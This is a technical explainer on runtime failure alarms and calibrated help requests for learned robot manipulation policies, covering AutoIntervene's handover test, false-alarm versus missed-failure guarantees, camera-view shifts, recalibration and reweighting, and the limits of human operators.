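*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes an alarm that passes control to an operator and later returns it to the policy. The system stores images and action chunks from successful runs. While the policy is in control, it checks five times per second whether the current images resemble stored ones and whether the proposed motion resembles what the robot did in those situations.

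Tang and Zhi used six held-out demonstrations to set the thresholds so that 5% of the checks in them would fail each test. This false-alarm rate is per check, not per run. A demonstration lasts about half a minute, or 150 checks, so seven or eight would fail each test even when everything is going well. The system therefore hands over only after two failed checks in a row, and Tang and Zhi claim no formal guarantee.

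In a test of the handover, the experimenters moved a box five centimetres so that the robot's grasp would miss the lid. The system called the operator and returned control correctly in all ten trials, and it interrupted none of ten normal runs. RND-DAgger, an earlier method that reacts to unfamiliar observations, called the operator in eight of the ten trials but also interrupted nine of the ten normal runs.

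When Tang and Zhi removed the image check, the system missed the moved box in all ten trials. The proposed motion still looked like a normal reach, but the box was no longer at its target. Checking motions alone may therefore miss failures in which the robot moves smoothly to the wrong place.

The operators' corrections were also useful for training. After two rounds with automatic handovers, average unassisted success on seven tasks rose from 30.9% to 80.0%, compared with 68.6% when operators decided when to step in and 56.0% when the team instead added ten complete demonstrations per task. Operators steered for an average of 123 seconds per task with automatic handovers and 180 seconds when they decided when to step in.

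### Why few false alarms doesn't mean few missed failures

An alarm calibrated on successful runs makes a different promise from KnowNo's. KnowNo's procedure limits how often the right step is missing from the set, even when its planner is often wrong. The alarm procedure limits only this probability:

P(alarm | success) ≤ α

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) formally states the false-alarm bound only for a new successful run from the same distribution, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect failures. An alarm that never sounds would satisfy it, as would one that sounds at random in 5% of runs.

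*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that its calibration does not guarantee that the alarm will detect failures, or that it will stay quiet when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. The paper limits false alarms because constant ones would make the system impractical for people to use.

Designers could limit missed failures by calibrating on failed runs. If they recorded the highest score in each of 19 failed runs and set the threshold at the second-lowest, the same ranking argument shows that the alarm would miss a new failure of the same kind at most 10% of the time. But this would not limit false alarms, and it is hard to collect every kind of failure. In one task, putting a square nut on a peg, Xu and colleagues saw a single policy fail in four ways: it failed to pick up the nut, dropped it early, dropped it late, or left it tilted on the peg.

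### How a changed camera view breaks the guarantee

Both kinds of guarantee require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Suppose a robot's prediction sets contain the right option in 90% of cases when the view is clear but in only 40% when there is glare. If 20% of cases have glare, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

The sets are now wrong in 20% of cases instead of 10%, and glare accounts for 12 of those 20 percentage points. If the lens gets smudged with the same effect and stays that way, the sets will be right in only 40% of cases until someone cleans it. The robot won't necessarily ask for more help, because a set can contain just one option and still be wrong.

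A change in what the camera sees can make an alarm interrupt the robot too often or too rarely. Xu and colleagues raised a simulated camera by ten centimetres partway through each run, and the original thresholds still worked well. On the real robot, they either crumpled the towel and added a blue spatula, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. Most of the alarm scores then performed worse with the original thresholds, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. They note that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

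It is more dangerous to miss a failure because the score stays low. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple robot readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score might barely change when the camera goes black. A frozen camera could be worse, since each frame looks normal.

Slower changes can also break the guarantee. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave. A changed scene may also alter the robot's speed, so a threshold that varies over time can apply the limit set from normal lifting scores while a slow robot is still grasping. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold for this reason, but its guarantee still covers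 only successful runs in familiar conditions.

### Recalibrating and reweighting

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate under the new conditions. This requires knowing that conditions have changed, and it makes sense only if the new ones will last for a while. Xu and colleagues found that new thresholds for each setting helped on the real robot. For the crumpled towel, they used 17 successful runs. Since the robot succeeded in about 60% of attempts, collecting them would take about 28 attempts.

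Even 17 runs are too few for a strict 5% guarantee. Four are used to compute the average score, which leaves 13 to set the margin. The highest threshold those 13 can give is their largest value, which a new successful run would exceed 1 time in 14, or about 7%.

Recalibrating an alarm on successful runs is also impossible when there are none, as with the frozen wrist camera on the real WidowX arm. In that case the robot should stop and wait for someone to fix the camera.

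Reweighting reuses the old calibration cases but gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. As Angelopoulos and Bates explain, the weight of a case is the probability of its input under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration scenes had glare and half of new scenes will have it. Each glare scene gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each clear scene gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56.

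The method needs no new labels, but the designers must know how common glare has become. It also assumes that the right action for a given image stays the same. This is false for a frozen camera, because the same image can now appear with many different arm positions. If no calibration scene had a black image, no weight can make up for the missing examples.

Reweighting also makes the calibration less precise. The 100 scenes give only about as much precision as 36 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for the effective number of cases, (Σw)² ÷ Σw². The true error rate could therefore be further from the target.

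### Wider thresholds and planned disturbances

Designers who can't describe the change in advance could enlarge the prediction sets as a safety margin, but they would still need an upper limit on the share of cases that change. If up to 5% of cases could change and their sets all miss the right answer, the sets in the other cases must contain it 0.90 ÷ 0.95 = 94.7% of the time to keep the overall rate at 90%. If up to 20% could fail this way, even perfect sets in the other cases could guarantee only 80% overall.

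Larger sets make the robot ask more questions, including in clear scenes where it didn't need to ask. Raising an alarm's threshold has the opposite effect, because the robot asks for help less often and misses more failures. A designer who wants a more cautious alarm has to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

Another approach is to train and calibrate the failure detector on likely disturbances. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this with SAFE's detector, using runs of VLAs with added objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions. They measured the result with F1, averaged over a wide range of error rates. F1 combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

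On a real arm controlled by π0, planned disturbances raised the detector's F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. The detector was still far from useful by this measure, since well over half of the test runs failed and always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues caution that the method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may not help with disturbances unlike the ones they collected.

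If a separate check can recognise the degraded images, the robot can ask for help every time one appears. In the glare example, this would add up to 20 questions per 100 tasks and prevent 12 errors, assuming that every wrong set leads to a wrong motion and that people answer correctly. Using the times from the earlier kitchen example, we can calculate that the questions take 40 minutes. Preventing 12 broken china mugs saves 600 minutes, but preventing 12 spills from a plastic mug saves only 48, so asking every time is barely worthwhile for the plastic mug.

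A check for camera faults needs no conformal guarantee if it measures the fault directly, as simple tests for black or repeated frames do. Glare is harder to detect because it can hide a handle while leaving most of the image intact. Conformal calibration is better suited to ambiguity present in the calibration data, such as an instruction that could refer to either of two bins.

### The limits of the person who helps

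A calibrated request is useful only if someone responds in time, and the experiments mostly make it easy to do so. In *AutoIntervene*, the operator steers the robot through a second pair of arms. These follow the robot's movements while the policy is in control, so the operator can start correcting without first lining them up. But someone has to be ready at the controls for the whole run, and the 123 seconds of steering per task don't include the time spent watching or waiting.

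A robot can do damage even when its alarm is fast. Two failed checks in a row are at least 0.2 seconds apart, and an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second covers five centimetres in that time. If a person then takes five seconds to react and the policy keeps running, the arm could travel more than a metre. The robot should therefore stop before it asks for help, in a way that suits whatever it is holding.

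The scene may change while the robot waits for an answer. Someone may move the cup, for example, so the robot needs a new image and new candidate motions before it acts on the answer. It also needs a plan in case nobody answers. It could retrace its recent path, even with a failed camera, because this requires only joint readings, but it might hit something that has moved into the way.

A user's wrong answer can be hard to detect afterwards. Suppose someone facing the robot says "left" and means their own left, which is the robot's right. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, the answer becomes part of the new instruction. The robot would then find a motion that matches that instruction and put the cup in the wrong bin, and nothing would prompt it to ask again.

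The person asked for help may also know no more than the robot. When glare washes out the robot's camera image, someone beside the table can still see the mug's handle, but a remote operator who relies on that camera cannot. The operator could still choose a bin from memory, but to guide a grasp they would need another camera or someone in the room.
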